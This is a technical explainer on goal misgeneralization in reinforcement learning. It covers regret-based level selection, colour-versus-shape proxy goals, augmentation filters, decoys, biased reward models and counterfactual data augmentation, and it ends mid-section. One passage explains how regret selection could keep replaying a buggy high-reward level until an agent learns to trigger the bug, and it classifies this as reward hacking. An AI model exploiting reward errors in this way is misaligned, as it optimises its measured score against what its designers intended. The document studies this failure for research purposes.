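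Selecting the levels with the lowest return, instead of the highest regret, fails because levels where walls seal off the cheese have the lowest return. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried it in Cheese in the Corner, about 80% of the stored levels were unsolvable in most runs, compared with 18% of the levels from the ordinary generator. The agents did badly even in ordinary levels. An unsolvable level has zero regret, since no agent could do better, so the regret-based methods quickly dropped such levels.

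Theorem 2 assumes that the agent sees the entire level. CoinRun shows only the area around the character, so some regret may be unavoidable. Suppose the path forks and the coin is equally likely to be off screen on either branch. Even the best agent picks the wrong branch half the time. A teacher that maximizes regret could keep choosing forks, where the agent can no longer improve, and neglect levels where it still can, such as one with the coin on a visible ledge. In *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) found that learning does stagnate in this way and proposed a refined objective that lets the agent keep improving on the other levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues add a term for the unavoidable regret to their guarantee and suggest that such a refinement would address the problem.

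### How the teacher searches

The theorem describes the end point of an ideal search. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used two existing algorithms to approximate it.

Prioritized level replay, mentioned earlier for its gains on Procgen, keeps a store of levels called a buffer. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) notes that the original method only selects among levels it has already encountered and has no robustness guarantee, and introduces a modified version with one. In the mazes, the modified version works as follows:

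1. It draws a batch of new levels from $\Lambda_\alpha$ and lets the agent play them without learning.
2. It estimates the agent's regret in each level.
3. It keeps the 4,096 levels with the highest estimates and discards the rest.
4. In about one cycle out of three, it skips the new levels and draws a batch from the buffer. The agent learns from these with PPO, and the algorithm updates their regret estimates.

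*Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2022) gives the rule for drawing from the buffer. In slightly changed notation, the probability of choosing level $i$ is

$$P(i) = (1-\rho)\,\frac{h(S_i)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j h(S_j)^{1/\tau}} + \rho\,\frac{c-c_i}{\sum_j (c-c_j)} .$$

$S_i$ is the estimated regret, and $h$ turns it into a priority, here based on the level's rank in the buffer. A small $\tau$ concentrates sampling on the top-ranked levels. The second fraction favours levels that the agent last played long ago, because the agent has changed since their regret was estimated. In this fraction, $c$ is the current episode count and $c_i$ is the episode in which the agent last played the level. Abdel Sadek and colleagues set both $\rho$ and $\tau$ to 0.1.

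ACCEL, from *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022), also makes new levels by randomly editing old ones. After training on a batch of levels from the buffer, it edits each level in the batch, making 12 edits per level in the maze experiments. It then estimates the agent's regret on the edited copies and stores those that score high enough. In the main experiments, an edit could add or remove a wall or move the mouse's starting point, but could not move the cheese. One distinguishing level with high regret can therefore produce many distinguishing copies with different walls.

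Both algorithms have to estimate regret, which requires the best possible return in a level. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared two estimates:

$$\hat G_{\text{oracle}} = \max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\theta) - \hat V_{\text{latest}}(\pi;\theta), \qquad \hat G_{\text{max}} = \hat V_{\text{max}}(\theta) - \hat V_{\text{latest}}(\pi;\theta).$$

In both estimates, $\hat V_{\text{latest}}$ is the agent's current average return in the level. The oracle estimate uses the true maximum return, which a program computes from the shortest path to the cheese or, in Keys and Chests, by checking 21,600 orders of collecting keys and opening chests. Computing it is feasible only because the games are tiny. The other estimate instead uses $\hat V_{\text{max}}$, the highest return the agent has achieved in that level, so it needs no knowledge of the game.

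The extra play used to score levels roughly doubled the computing time, from about 40 minutes to 80 per run in the simpler games, although the agent learned from the same number of steps.

### Where regret helped and where it didn't

| Game | Plain randomization | Selection by regret |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Learns the intended goal from about 10% | All methods succeed at 1%, and some at smaller shares |
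| Cheese on a Dish | From about 1% | Succeeds at smaller shares |
| Keys and Chests | From about 10% | ACCEL with the oracle succeeds down to 0.001%; ACCEL without it does worse than plain randomization |
| CoinRun (Langosco and colleagues) | Mostly at 2%; nothing between 0% and 2% tried | Not tested |

ACCEL with the oracle estimate was robust in all three games at every share of distinguishing levels above zero. At 0.001%, the generator would produce only about 16 such levels in a run of 200 million training steps, by the same rough count. Plain randomization would show the agent each of these once, whereas ACCEL can store and copy them.

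Prioritized level replay with the estimate from past returns was the least robust combination. It can replay distinguishing levels but can't create more of them, so it has little to replay when the generator rarely produces one. Every method except ACCEL with the oracle failed in at least one game when the share of distinguishing levels was low enough. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also put the cheese in each of 122 positions in a single maze and found that even some successful agents missed it in certain places.

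In Keys and Chests, ACCEL did worse than plain randomization when it estimated regret from past returns. The levels that distinguish the goal from its proxy have only 3 chests, so the agent is unlikely to achieve a high return by chance. The highest recorded return therefore stays too low, and ACCEL underestimates the regret in the levels the agent most needs to practise. It then makes edited copies of the wrong levels.

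The same blind spot can appear in a simple maze. If a mouse always walks to the corner and has never reached the cheese in a given level, its best past return and current return are both 0. Its estimated regret is therefore 0, while the oracle regret would be near 1. The method depends on the agent occasionally reaching the intended reward by chance. An agent with a firmly established proxy goal does so less often, which is a reason to start the search early in training.

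Follow-up work in 2026 has returned to estimating regret, mostly without planted proxy goals. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reviews other estimators. PAIRED compares the agent with a second trained agent, whose performance can be a poor estimate of the true maximum return. FARR trains a separate policy to solve each level, which takes a lot of compute when learning a level takes many steps. *Dreaming in Code* favours levels that the agent solves intermittently, so it would also skip a level where the mouse never reaches the cheese.

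*Frontier Learning* (2026) applies regret to language models that train on reasoning problems. A problem that the model solves in 2 of 8 attempts has a regret of $1-2/8=0.75$, and a problem that it never solves has a regret of 0. This rule sensibly excludes impossible problems, but it also excludes solvable ones that the model always gets wrong in the same way.

*PACE* (2026) instead aims for the highest average return on unseen levels, and describes the ideal training levels as those whose updates move the agent toward that target. A wrong goal lowers this average only on levels that expose it, so if most unseen levels are ordinary, following the proxy again lowers the average very little. Worst-case regret was supposed to remove this weakness. No one seems to have repeated the maze experiments with these newer methods yet.

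### Starting with no distinguishing levels

With $\alpha=0$, the generator always puts the cheese in the corner and ACCEL's usual edits leave it there, so there are no levels with the cheese elsewhere to select. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore tested other kinds of edit.

In the least restricted version, the last of the 12 edits puts the cheese in a random place or, in Keys and Chests, picks one of the two kinds of level at random. With this version and either regret estimate, ACCEL filled its buffer with distinguishing levels and prevented goal misgeneralization, even when the training distribution contained no such levels.

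Another version moved the cheese only as often as the generator did. Each edited copy had a probability of $1-\alpha$ of reverting to an ordinary level, so the algorithm struggled to accumulate distinguishing levels. This version did worse than the edits that never moved the cheese, because those preserved the distinguishing levels already found. A mixture of the two performed somewhere in between, as one would expect.

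The success at $\alpha=0$ shows that selecting levels by regret can find what the training data lack, but only among levels that the edits can reach. Someone still had to decide that the cheese could move. A designer could make that decision for every object in the game without suspecting any particular proxy, which is easier than guessing the proxy in advance. In a more complicated environment, many more things might have to vary, and the teacher cannot vary any that the designer left out.

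### Levels that exist and rewards that are right

Both the theorem and the experiments assume that training can include distinguishing levels once the search has identified them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues argue that simulators and learned models of environments now cover a very wide range of situations. Theorem 2 does not cover an agent's behaviour on a kind of level that the teacher could not have chosen. For cases where every available level is non-distinguishing, they point to a different approach, in which the agent detects an unfamiliar situation and asks an expert what to do.

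The other assumption is that the reward is correct in distinguishing levels. This holds in the mazes because the program gives a reward exactly when the mouse reaches the cheese. In practice, designers usually check a reward against the situations they expect, which are mostly the ordinary ones. Suppose the maze reward came instead from a pressure plate under the corner where the cheese normally lies. It would be correct in every ordinary level, but once the cheese moved, it would still reward the mouse for going to the corner. The corner-seeking agent would then have zero measured regret, and adding distinguishing levels would reinforce the proxy.

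Selecting levels by regret might even make an occasional reward error worse. If a bug once gives a large reward in some odd level, the estimate from past returns uses that episode's return as the best achieved there. The agent's later returns fall short of it, so the level keeps a high estimated regret and keeps returning to training until the agent learns to trigger the bug. Plain randomization would show the agent that level only as often as the generator produced it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues did not test faulty rewards, so this is a prediction from the estimator's formula.

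An agent that learned to exploit the bug would be optimizing the reward it was given. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* classifies this kind of failure as reward hacking, in which an agent does well by its training reward but badly by the one its designers meant, and discusses it separately from goal misgeneralization. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that rewards may be wrong in rare levels. They suggest that future methods could treat the intended goal as uncertain in those levels and look for behaviour that is safe despite the uncertainty.

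## What if the goal is recognised by its colour or shape?

The wrong goals in CoinRun and the corner mazes were places and directions, which image filters barely affect. An agent can also pursue the wrong goal when the rewarded object has several visible features and the agent can't tell from training which of them matters. A colour filter directly changes one of the features the agent might be pursuing, so image augmentation and structural randomization can have much the same effect.

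### A yellow line, a yellow gem and a red line

In a second version of their maze, Langosco and colleagues replaced the cheese with a yellow diagonal line in a random spot, so that no location could serve as a proxy. After training, they put two objects in each maze, a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, also in random spots. The agent occasionally got stuck in a corner, but it went for the gem in 89% of 102 cases, not counting mazes where the route to the gem led through the red line.

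This counts as goal misgeneralization if the designers wanted the agent to go to lines, but not if they wanted it to go to yellow objects. The reward didn't distinguish between these goals, because every training maze contained a single object that was both yellow and a line. Langosco and colleagues suggest that a more varied environment or a different inductive bias may be necessary to produce the intended behaviour.

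The 89% is less striking than it looks, because the agent often could not see both objects. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that the game shrinks each picture from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64 before the agent receives it. In a sample of 100 levels, this made the line disappear about half the time and the gem about 20% of the time. If the line was invisible in half of the 102 cases and the agent took the gem in all of those, it took the gem in only 78% of the cases where it could see both. Objects that remained visible often covered only one to four pixels, enough to show a colour but hardly enough to show a shape.

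### Which colour channel the agent uses

Ramanauskas and Şimşek then built a simpler maze in which both objects were always visible. It had 5 by 5 cells and no dead ends, so the agent could always reach one object without crossing the other. Reaching either object ended the episode. They also redrew the lines and gems in pure colours. A training run took about 40 minutes of computing time instead of 40 hours, so they could train over 1,000 agents and test them in more than 10 million episodes.

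They began by training 100 agents to reach a yellow line. The agents differed only in their random seed, which determined the network's initial weights and the training levels. As in the original experiment, most strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, though several had no preference. But when the line was green instead of red, many agents preferred it to the gem. They appeared to follow colour in the first test and shape in the second.

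The explanation lies in how a computer stores colour. The agent receives each image as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Pure yellow is full red plus full green, so a network can find a yellow line using either of those channels alone. On a black background, the channel it uses determines which test objects it can see:

| Objects in the test | Visible in the red channel | Visible in the green channel |
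|---|---|---|
| Red line and yellow gem | Both | Only the gem |
| Green line and yellow gem | Only the gem | Both |
| Red line and green line | Only the red line | Only the green line |

An agent that uses only the green channel can't see the red line, so it goes to the gem. Given a green line and the yellow gem, it sees two equally bright objects that differ only in shape, and the line matches what it trained on. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suspected that the red line was rarely chosen in the first test because Procgen's background textures favour some colours over others.

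They therefore trained another 100 agents on black backgrounds, and the results for red and green lines became much more alike. When these agents had to choose between a red and a green line, they split roughly evenly, though many had no strong preference. An agent's preference for green over red lines predicted its preference for the yellow gem over the red line, with an $R^2$ of 0.56, accounting for 56% of the variation between agents.

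That leaves much unexplained. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it may have learned to recognise lines and to favour green ones. The researchers also trained 100 agents to reach a red line, which is visible in only one channel. They expected no goal misgeneralization because the agents had no choice of channel. But when they tested these agents with a yellow line and a red gem, about half pursued the line and half the gem, and the researchers don't know why.

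Ramanauskas and Şimşek also found rare preferences when they trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which is visible in all three colour channels, and tested each agent on 11 pairs of objects. Only one of the 512 was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Another did worse than random movement when both lines were pure red, green or blue. Because the reward did not determine which cue an agent should follow, changing the seed was enough to change the goal. Testing one agent is therefore weak evidence of what the same procedure would produce next time.

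Brown and Young found that shape influenced their maze agents' choices between coloured objects more than colour did. In the model they fitted to these choices, a cross had a strength of 8.9, whereas red had 4.5 and black 1.6. They drew each object in a square of 16 by 16 pixels, which made its shape much easier to see than in the original yellow-line maze. They also used a different kind of network, and attribute the result to its known bias towards shape.

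### What colour filters should do to the yellow line

Neither Langosco and colleagues nor Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained their agents with colour filters, so the effects in this table are predictions.

| Filter, applied to every training image | What happens to the yellow line | If lines are the goal | If yellow objects are the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour jitter with small hue shifts | It stays yellowish | The wrong cue survives | The goal survives |
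| Colour jitter with hue shifts of up to 180° | It can take any hue | The wrong cue is hard to use | The goal is hard to learn |
| Greyscale | It becomes a bright grey line | Brightness replaces colour as a cue | The agent can confuse yellow with other bright colours |
| Random convolution | Its colour changes at every update | The wrong cue is hard to use | The goal is hard to learn |

Hue is an angle on a colour wheel, with red at 0°, yellow at 60° and green at 120°. Shifting yellow by up to 18° in either direction leaves it between 42° and 78°, so an agent could still learn to look for something yellowish. Shifts of up to 180° can turn yellow into any hue.

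Converting images to greyscale does not remove all information about colour. The usual formula adds 30% of the red value, 59% of the green and 11% of the blue. On a scale up to 255, a yellow line has a brightness of about 226 and a red one 76. An agent trained and tested in greyscale could therefore still prefer the yellow gem, because it is as bright as the training line.

Random convolution keeps remixing the three colour channels, so a network that looked for the line in one channel would repeatedly fail during training. This should also make an agent's goal depend less on its seed. Lee and colleagues' experiment with photographs of bright dogs and dark cats supports this, since random convolution made their classifier rely much less on brightness. But the agent can switch to shape only if the shape is visible. In the original maze, a line may cover a single pixel, so removing colour would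 leave almost nothing to recognise.

### Choosing a filter means choosing a goal

Two designers could use the same maze, yellow line and reward but want the agent to learn different goals. A designer who wants it to collect lines should train with strong colour filters, while one who wants it to collect yellow objects should avoid those filters or use one that blurs shapes and preserves colours. Since the levels and rewards are the same for both, the designers specify the goal through their choice of filter.

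Ma and colleagues say colour filters rely on prior knowledge of how the training and test environments differ, and Ko and Ok (2022), in *Efficient Scheduling of Data Augmentation for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, treat augmentation as a prior about which changes preserve an image's meaning. Here, the prior must also include what the designers want. An augmentation is usually considered suitable if it leaves the value of each action unchanged, but this test doesn't help the designers choose one. When a maze contains only one object, going to it is the best action whatever its colour, so recolouring passes the test for both designers. It fails only when the maze contains another object to choose, such as a red line next to a yellow one.

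The same conflict arises in image recognition. *Planckian Jitter* (2022) notes that strong colour jitter helps when colour is irrelevant, such as in recognising cars, but harms recognition when colour is critical, such as with birds and vegetables. It proposes a filter that imitates only the colour changes caused by different kinds of light.

Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026), in *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, tested what happens when colour is part of the goal. They trained vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. These models learned from demonstrations, without a reward, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about reinforcement learning.

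In simulation, strong colour jitter with hue shifts of up to 180° seemed harmless. On one set of tasks, the model trained with jitter succeeded in 89.8% of episodes, compared with 89.4% for a model trained without it. When Watanabe and colleagues made the test images grey, the model trained without jitter fell to 10.0%, while the one trained with it scored 90.5%. The model trained with jitter had learned to do without colour, and these tasks could be solved that way.

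In one test, a real robot arm had to pick up a red or a blue ball of the same shape, as instructed. The ordinary model succeeded in 78.8% of 80 trials, and the model trained with colour jitter succeeded in 48.8%. The jittered model grasped the wrong ball in about 90% of its failures. It therefore picked the right ball 39 times and the wrong one about 37 times, which is more or less random. A third model, trained with varied saturation, brightness, contrast and sharpness but fixed hue, succeeded in 95.0% of trials and never picked the wrong ball.

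Shifting every hue in a picture by the same angle preserves some colour information. Red is always 120° ahead of blue on the colour wheel, so a network could in principle compare the two balls and work out which was originally red. The jittered model evidently did not do this. A network may learn to ignore a cue that is still readable if another cue is much easier to use.

However, keeping hue fixed doesn't teach a model to use colour. A different model, $\pi_{0.5}$, succeeded in only 47.5% of these trials without augmentation and 51.3% with hue fixed. In both cases, most of its failures involved the wrong ball. Watanabe and colleagues suspect its earlier training is the cause.

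### Decoy objects

Structural randomization can use the reward to indicate which feature defines the goal. The designer adds a decoy, an object that shares a feature with the goal but earns no reward. If the goal is to reach lines, adding a yellow gem as a decoy makes "go to yellow objects" a poor strategy, without changing any colours.

Brown and Young's model of how preferences form shows how this could work. It gives each feature a weight and treats an object's value as the sum of its features' weights. The simplest version assumes that the network learns all features equally easily and does not confuse them. For a yellow line as the goal and a yellow gem as the decoy, the values are

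$$v_{\text{goal}} = w_{\text{yellow}} + w_{\text{line}}, \qquad v_{\text{decoy}} = w_{\text{yellow}} + w_{\text{gem}}.$$

The model predicts that the agent reaches the goal first with probability

$$p_{\text{goal}} = \frac{e^{v_{\text{goal}}}}{e^{v_{\text{goal}}}+e^{v_{\text{decoy}}}+1},$$

and the decoy with probability $p_{\text{decoy}}$, which has $e^{v_{\text{decoy}}}$ on top. The remaining probability, $p_{\text{neither}}$, is that of reaching neither object. Training increases $p_{\text{goal}}$, and in this special case their formula for the update reduces to

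$$\Delta w_{\text{line}} \propto 1-p_{\text{goal}}, \qquad \Delta w_{\text{yellow}} \propto p_{\text{neither}}, \qquad \Delta w_{\text{gem}} \propto -p_{\text{decoy}}.$$

If all weights start at zero, each probability is one third. The weight for "line" then grows twice as fast as the weight for "yellow", and the weight for "gem" falls. Once the agent reliably reaches one object or the other, the weight for "yellow" stops growing, because it no longer helps the agent reach the right one. Without the decoy, the weights for "yellow" and "line" would grow at the same rate, and a red line and a yellow gem would have equal values.

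Brown and Young trained some of their agents with distractor objects that earned nothing. They fitted the model only to agents trained without distractors, then used it to predict the choices of agents trained with them. Its average error was 0.15, compared with 0.37 for a prediction that gave every outcome equal probability. This supports the model in general but does not measure how well a decoy that shares the goal's colour corrects a wrong goal. The nearest measurement comes from Cheese on a Dish, where the decoy is an empty dish and plain randomization needed it in about 1% of levels.

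The model also shows how a single type of decoy can fail. The agent may learn to avoid gems but still be attracted to a yellow ring. The designer should therefore use decoys of many shapes. Their positions should vary too, or the agent may just learn where to go, as it could have in Lee and colleagues' test with gold and silver coins.

What happens when the agent touches a decoy also matters. If the episode continues, an agent could visit every yellow object until it finds the line. With a discount factor of 0.999, a detour of ten steps reduces its reward by only about 1%. In Brown and Young's mazes, the agent loses 0.1 points per step and earns 1 point for reaching the goal, so the same detour cancels out the goal's reward. A decoy that ends the episode without a reward, as the dish does, penalises a wrong choice even more.

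The appropriate filters, decoys and rewards depend on the goal:

| Intended goal | Suitable filter | Decoys that earn nothing | Other objects that should earn reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any line | Strong recolouring | Yellow gems and rings | Red and blue lines |
| Any yellow object | One that hides shape but keeps colour | Red and blue lines | Yellow gems and rings |
| Only yellow lines | None that hides colour or shape | Yellow gems and red lines | None |

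If only yellow lines count, colour and shape both matter, and hiding either removes information the agent needs to recognise the goal. Decoys still work, because the agent is rewarded for a yellow line but not for an object that shares only its colour or only its shape.

Decoys can also reveal a badly chosen filter. In mazes with a single object, an agent trained with strong recolouring earns the full reward even if the filter hides the colour its designers care about. If the designers add a red line that earns nothing, the agent will often choose the wrong line and its return will drop. The red and blue balls revealed the same problem in the jittered robot model.

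### Reward models that learn colour

Decoys help only if the reward is correct when they are present. Designers who can't write a reward by hand often train a reward model instead, a network that learns from people's preferences between pairs of recorded behaviours. An agent then trains on the model's scores. If $r(A)$ is the total reward the model gives to recording $A$, the usual formula for the probability that a person prefers it to recording $B$ is

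$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)}+e^{r(B)}}.$$

Training adjusts $r$ to match the recorded preferences. If people always prefer the recording with the large red box to the one with the small blue box, a model that rewards redness fits their preferences as well as one that rewards size.

Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, tested this with a simulated robot arm, a red cube and a blue cube. In four tasks, the arm had to pick up, push, place or pull the larger cube. During training, the larger cube was always red in the pick and pull tasks and always blue in the other two. A program generated 500 preferences per task, always choosing the recording with the larger cube. The researchers then swapped the colours and measured how often each reward model ranked two recordings correctly from camera images.

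| Task | Original colours, trained on one task | Swapped colours, trained on one task | Swapped colours, trained on all four tasks | Swapped colours, all four tasks with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick | 83.3% | 16.7% | 53.3% | 96.0% |
| Push | 100% | 61.0% | 86.7% | 100% |
| Place | 98.0% | 46.0% | 83.3% | 100% |
| Pull | 100% | 5.3% | 58.7% | 98.0% |

Guessing would be right half the time, so the pull model's 5.3% accuracy means it almost always ranked the wrong cube higher. An agent trained on its scores would learn to pull the small red cube. More data of the same kind helped only a little. In a version with two tasks and numerical inputs instead of images, ten times as many preferences raised the standard multi-task model's accuracy on the swapped pick task from 57.3% to 69.3%.

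Training on all four tasks helped even without reasons, probably because the larger cube was red in some tasks and blue in others. A single rule such as "red is good" could no longer fit every task, although a model could still learn which colour to prefer in each one. Designers could vary the colours deliberately, for instance by including preferences between large and small cubes of the same colour.

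The preferences that train the reward model must include this variation. If the designers randomize colours only when they train the agent, the faulty reward model will still reward the red cube, and the new levels will reinforce the wrong goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward is correct in levels that distinguish the intended goal from the wrong one, and that assumption fails here.

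Strong recolouring would be an appropriate filter for this reward model, since size is what counts, but Hwang and colleagues did not try it. They added a short reason to each preference instead, such as "the cube is larger". A language model turns the reason into a vector $\psi$, and the reward model represents each recording as a vector $\phi$. Their method splits $\phi$ into a part that points in the direction of $\psi$ and a remainder:

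$$\phi_{\parallel} = \frac{\phi\cdot\psi}{\lVert\psi\rVert^2}\,\psi, \qquad \phi_{\perp} = \phi-\phi_{\parallel}.$$

Training requires the reward from $\phi_{\parallel}$ to explain the preference. The version in the table also penalizes any difference between the two recordings' rewards from $\phi_{\perp}$. Colour can then have little influence on the ranking, unless the network mixes it into the direction for size.

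With numerical inputs, the method reached 78.3% accuracy on the swapped pick task when only a quarter of the preferences came with reasons, compared with 54.0% for a single-task model without reasons. It also worked when the misleading colour was in the background. In one pushing task, the floor was blue in the preferred recordings and grey in the others. After Hwang and colleagues swapped the colours, a standard model ranked 23.3% of pairs correctly, and the better of their two versions ranked 79.3% correctly.

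Like choosing a filter, giving a reason is a way to tell the learning algorithm what matters, but it leaves the image unchanged. The quality of a reason also depends on the person who gives it. A program wrote the reasons in these experiments, and Hwang and colleagues caution that reasons from people may be unreliable or expensive to collect.

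## Can correlations be broken without new levels or new rewards?

Moving the coin requires control of the level generator, and adding decoys requires a reward that stays correct when they are present. Designers often have neither. A robotics team may have only recorded movements in which two things always happened together, and no simulator to separate them. Several groups have tried editing the recordings so that an agent also learns from combinations that never occurred. Another approach shows an agent new levels without telling it what earns reward there.

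### Swapping parts of recorded steps

*Counterfactual Data Augmentation using Locally Factored Dynamics* (Pitis, Creager and Garg, 2020) describes counterfactual data augmentation, or CoDA, which makes new data by combining parts of existing recordings. It relies on objects moving independently for a time. In billiards, any ball may eventually hit any other, but at a given moment most of them roll alone. If one recording shows a red ball rolling on the left of the table and another shows a blue ball rolling on the right, a program can copy the blue ball's movement into the first recording. Nobody recorded the resulting step, but it obeys the physics of the table.

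CoDA needs the state as a list of separate objects. It also needs a function, the mask, that gives the objects and parts of the action that influence each object's next state. From two recorded steps, $(s,a,s')$ and $(\hat s,\hat a,\hat s')$, it makes a new one as follows:

1. It uses the mask to divide each step into groups of objects that do not influence one another.
2. It picks a group that stands alone in both steps.
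3. It replaces that group's state, actions and next state in the first step with those from the second.
4. It applies the mask to the new combination and discards the result if the group no longer stands alone.

The second step excludes a ball that was colliding in the recording, because its next position depends on another ball that isn't copied with it. The fourth excludes combinations that bring two balls into contact. The same physical rules must also hold in both recordings and in the combination. Pitis and colleagues give the example of two rooms, one of which has an icy floor. Within either room, the floor and the robot's movement look independent, but a movement copied from the icy room is wrong in the dry one.

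If every recorded step splits into the same $m$ independent groups, swapping groups between $n$ steps can yield up to $n^m$ combinations, so 10 steps with three groups give up to 1,000. In a version of Pong with two paddles and a ball, an agent trained on 25,000 recorded steps succeeded 13.2% of the time. Adding an equal number of swapped steps raised this to 43.8%. With 250,000 recorded steps, the gain shrank to less than ten percentage points. Swapping helped agents learn more from the same recordings, but these scores don't measure which goals the agents learned.

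Pitis and colleagues treat image augmentation as a special case of the same idea. Textures, lighting and camera position have no influence on the physical state, so a program can replace them in any step without checking for collisions or changing the reward. CoDA also swaps objects that matter to the task, which can make the recorded reward wrong. In one of their games, the program scored the new steps with the true reward function. In Pong, it used a reward function learned from the recordings.

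### When the parts overlap

Swapping fails when one object influences several others at once. If a robot arm pushes two boxes, its movement helps determine where both go, so neither box can be treated as independent. *MoCoDA* (Pitis, Creager and colleagues, 2022) avoids this problem with a learned model that predicts each object's next state only from the things that influence it, known as its parents. The model can therefore be accurate for a new combination of objects, as long as each set of parents occurred often enough in the recordings.

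The program generates combinations that keep the recorded frequencies within each set of parents but otherwise vary as much as possible. It then predicts what happens next, labels each step with the reward for the task the agent has to learn, and trains the agent on these labeled steps.

The robotics test of this method, HookSweep2, has a correlation built into its recordings. A simulated arm uses a hook to sweep one of two boxes to a side of the table and always leaves the other in the centre. The new task is to sweep both boxes to the same side. The results table gives the success rates of two algorithms designed to learn from recordings alone.

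| Training data | BCQ | TD3-BC |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings only | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| MoCoDA | 20.7% | 38.7% |
| MoCoDA, with box positions spread evenly | 64.7% | 84.0% |
| The same, but the model ignores which objects influence which | 15.3% | 26.0% |

The agents learned to handle a situation missing from their data without anyone building new levels. However, the researchers had to supply the correct reward for the new task and specify which objects influence which. They also had to know that the box positions mattered in order to spread them evenly.

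### Could a swap move the coin?

None of these experiments started from a planted proxy goal, but the conditions for a valid swap suggest where the method could help. It could not help in Cheese in the Corner, because every recorded piece of cheese lies in the same cell and swapping them changes nothing.

Parts of recorded steps can be recombined more freely in CoinRun, because its levels differ in length. When a recorded step shows the character touching the coin at the end of a short level, the two influence each other, so they have to stay together. The end wall could come from a longer level, provided that the character isn't touching it and the program can fill in the ground between the coin and the wall. The new step would show the character collecting a coin halfway along a level, and the recorded reward of 10 would still apply.

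The opposite case is harder. To learn that the wall alone is worthless, the agent needs a step in which it reaches the wall and gets no reward. No swap can produce one, because every successful recording ends when the character touches the coin at the wall. A learned model could predict such a step, but it would also have to predict the reward, and a reward model trained on the same recordings might have learned that reaching the wall earns a reward. Nobody seems to have tried this experiment, which would need CoinRun's state as a list of objects instead of the usual image.

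### A swap rule for spurious correlations

Ding and colleagues, whose example of traffic and daylight came up earlier, designed a swapping method specifically to break correlations. They call it RSC-SAC, because it feeds edited experience to the standard algorithm SAC. For some of the recorded steps in each batch, the program picks one of the numbers that make up the state, $s_t^i$, and overwrites it with the corresponding number from another step $k$:

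$$s_t^i \leftarrow s_k^i, \qquad k = \arg\max_k \frac{\lVert s_t^i - s_k^i\rVert^2}{\sum_{\neg i}\lVert s_t^{\neg i} - s_k^{\neg i}\rVert^2}.$$

Here $s^{\neg i}$ stands for all the numbers in the state except number $i$. The rule searches for a step that differs as much as possible in number $i$ and as little as possible in everything else. If number $i$ is the brightness of a dark, empty road, the program searches for a bright scene that is otherwise similar and produces an empty road in daylight.

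The rule doesn't check whether the swap is physically valid. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that it sometimes breaks real causal links as well as spurious ones, which can lower performance. They therefore use a second network to predict the next state and the reward from the edited state and the action, instead of reusing the recorded outcome. This network includes a learned table of zeros and ones, called the causal graph, that sets which inputs may influence which outputs. A penalty on the number of ones pushes the network to drop inputs it doesn't need.

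Making an agent robust to random noise is an older way to prepare it for change, but a small constructed example from the paper shows why it may not help here. An episode lasts $T$ steps, and the first step is worth 1 point. The agent then chooses between two actions. One leads to a state worth 1 point in every later step, and the other to a state worth nothing. A hidden variable determines which action is good, and during training it is always the first action.

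Noise that is equally likely to knock the agent off course after either action never makes the second action better, so the agent keeps choosing the first. If the second action is the good one three times out of four in the test, the agent averages $1+(T-1)/4$ points, while choosing by coin flip averages $1+(T-1)/2$ whatever the hidden variable does. With 100 steps, the agent averages about 26 points and the coin flip about 50.

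### Eight tasks and two kinds of correlation

To test the method, Ding and colleagues built four driving tasks in the Carla simulator and four robot-arm tasks in the Robosuite simulator. They divided the tasks by the kind of correlation involved. A distraction correlation links something relevant to the task with something irrelevant, such as a cube's position with its colour. A composition correlation links two things that both matter, such as a cube's position with the position of the plate it has to go on.

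Each agent trained with the correlation in place and was then tested with the correlation changed. A score of 1 equals the standard SAC agent's score under training conditions. The noise column shows scores for an agent trained with Gaussian noise added to the state.

| Task | Kind | In training | In the shifted test | SAC | Noise | RSC-SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | Distraction | Heavy traffic by day, none in the evening | The reverse | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
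| CarType | Distraction | Slow trucks, fast motorcycles | The reverse | 0.63 | 0.53 | 1.03 |
| Lift | Distraction | Green cube on the left, red on the right | The reverse | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.98 |
| Wipe | Distraction | Direction of the dirty strip matches the side where a cube lies | The opposite match | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.85 |
| Behavior | Composition | The other car speeds up | It slows down to block the road | 0.13 | 0.16 | 1.02 |
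| Crossing | Composition | Pedestrian crosses on green | Pedestrian crosses on red | 0.81 | 0.47 | 1.04 |
| Stack | Composition | Cube and plate on the same side | On opposite sides | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.77 |
| Door | Composition | Near doors have low handles, far doors high ones | The reverse | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.61 |

RSC-SAC did best in all eight tasks. Gaussian noise made agents worse than plain SAC in six of them. Ding and colleagues also tried uniform noise, which never raised a score by more than 0.02. RSC-SAC lost little performance under the original training conditions, where it scored between 0.92 and 1.06.

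The composition tasks were harder. Across the four of them, SAC averaged 0.32 and RSC-SAC 0.86, compared with 0.48 and 0.96 on the distraction tasks. RSC-SAC fell furthest short of full recovery in Stack and Door, where the agent has to coordinate the positions of two things.

MoCoDA scored between 0.01 and 0.50 in the shifted tests, but Ding and colleagues gave it an estimated causal graph instead of the true one. It scored only 0.41 to 0.79 even without any shift, so its failure may come mostly from the estimated graph.

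### Dropping an input or recombining two

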